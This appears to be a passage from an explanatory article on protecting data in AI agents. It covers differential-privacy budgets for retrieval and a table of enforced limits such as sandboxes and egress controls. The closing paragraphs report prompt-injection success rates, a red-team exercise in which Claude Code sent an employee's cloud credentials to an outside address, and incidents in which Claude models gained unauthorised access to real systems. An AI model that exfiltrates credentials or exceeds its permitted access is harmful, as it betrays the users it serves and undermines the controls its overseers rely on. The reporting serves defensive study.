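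Even an ε of 10 is a weak guarantee, since it allows one document to make an answer about 22,000 times more likely. In a test on conversations between patients and doctors, an attack that guesses whether a document is in the collection scored about 0.6 without the method and 0.5 with it, which is no better than chance. But an ε of 10 would allow a score of up to 0.99995, according to Zhang, who also worked on *Private-RAG*. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the test result, which is evidence about that attack and that collection. The theorem's guarantee also applies to each document rather than each person, so if a patient has 20 records, the general limit on what the system reveals about that patient is an ε of 200.

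One budget has to cover all of an agent's channels, including replies, web queries, saved notes, citations, logs and timing. Showing an original document as a source removes its protection, just as copying out a raw record does.

The developer can avoid this accounting by applying differential privacy once, before the agent starts. Zhang describes DP-SynRAG, which uses an ε of 10 and a δ of 0.001 to create an artificial collection of documents. If the agent can reach only that collection, its queries, notes and replies are post-processing and add nothing to the privacy loss, even over years of use. However, the agent can't recover any detail that the artificial collection left out. A δ of 0.001 is also large, because it alone would permit a system to publish each record word for word with a probability of one in 1,000. For a clinic with 10,000 records, that would be about ten records.

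Another approach is to release only a few words. *Private-RAG* adds noise to the answer itself, whereas *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a method that privately selects keywords that recur across answers based on different documents, then writes the final answer from those keywords. Zhang notes that the method starts to outperform a model without documents at an ε of about 2 per answer. Over 100 answers, though, the best general rule for adding up the privacy losses gives a total ε of about 192.

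None of these methods would work for booking Anna's blood test, because they limit how much any single record can affect the result, and her appointment depends on her own record.

### Which limits hold when the model is fooled

Deployed products combine limits that software enforces with decisions that people or models have to make.

| Restriction | What software enforces | What still depends on judgement |
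|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Browsing from stored pages only; Deep Research and Agent Mode off | Which apps administrators trust; users can also turn the mode off for one chat |
| Claude Code's sandbox | No network access except to approved domains | Whether the user approves a new domain, unless an administrator has blocked this |
| Claude Cowork's virtual machine | Code can open only the folders the user has shared | Which folders and outside services the user connects |
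| Anthropic's egress limits | The speed at which data can leave | Whether monitoring recognises a theft in time |
| Claude Code's auto mode | No fixed limit | Whether a model recognises a harmful action |

People do not necessarily make safer decisions than models. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Auto mode, which makes many of these decisions for users, caught about 83% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In a prompt injection test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts.

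An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why limits enforced outside the model matter. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but also asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a prompt-injection filter had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the credentials where Claude could not read them, would have stopped the theft whatever Claude did.

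Hard limits work only if someone sets them up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake in another company's test environment.
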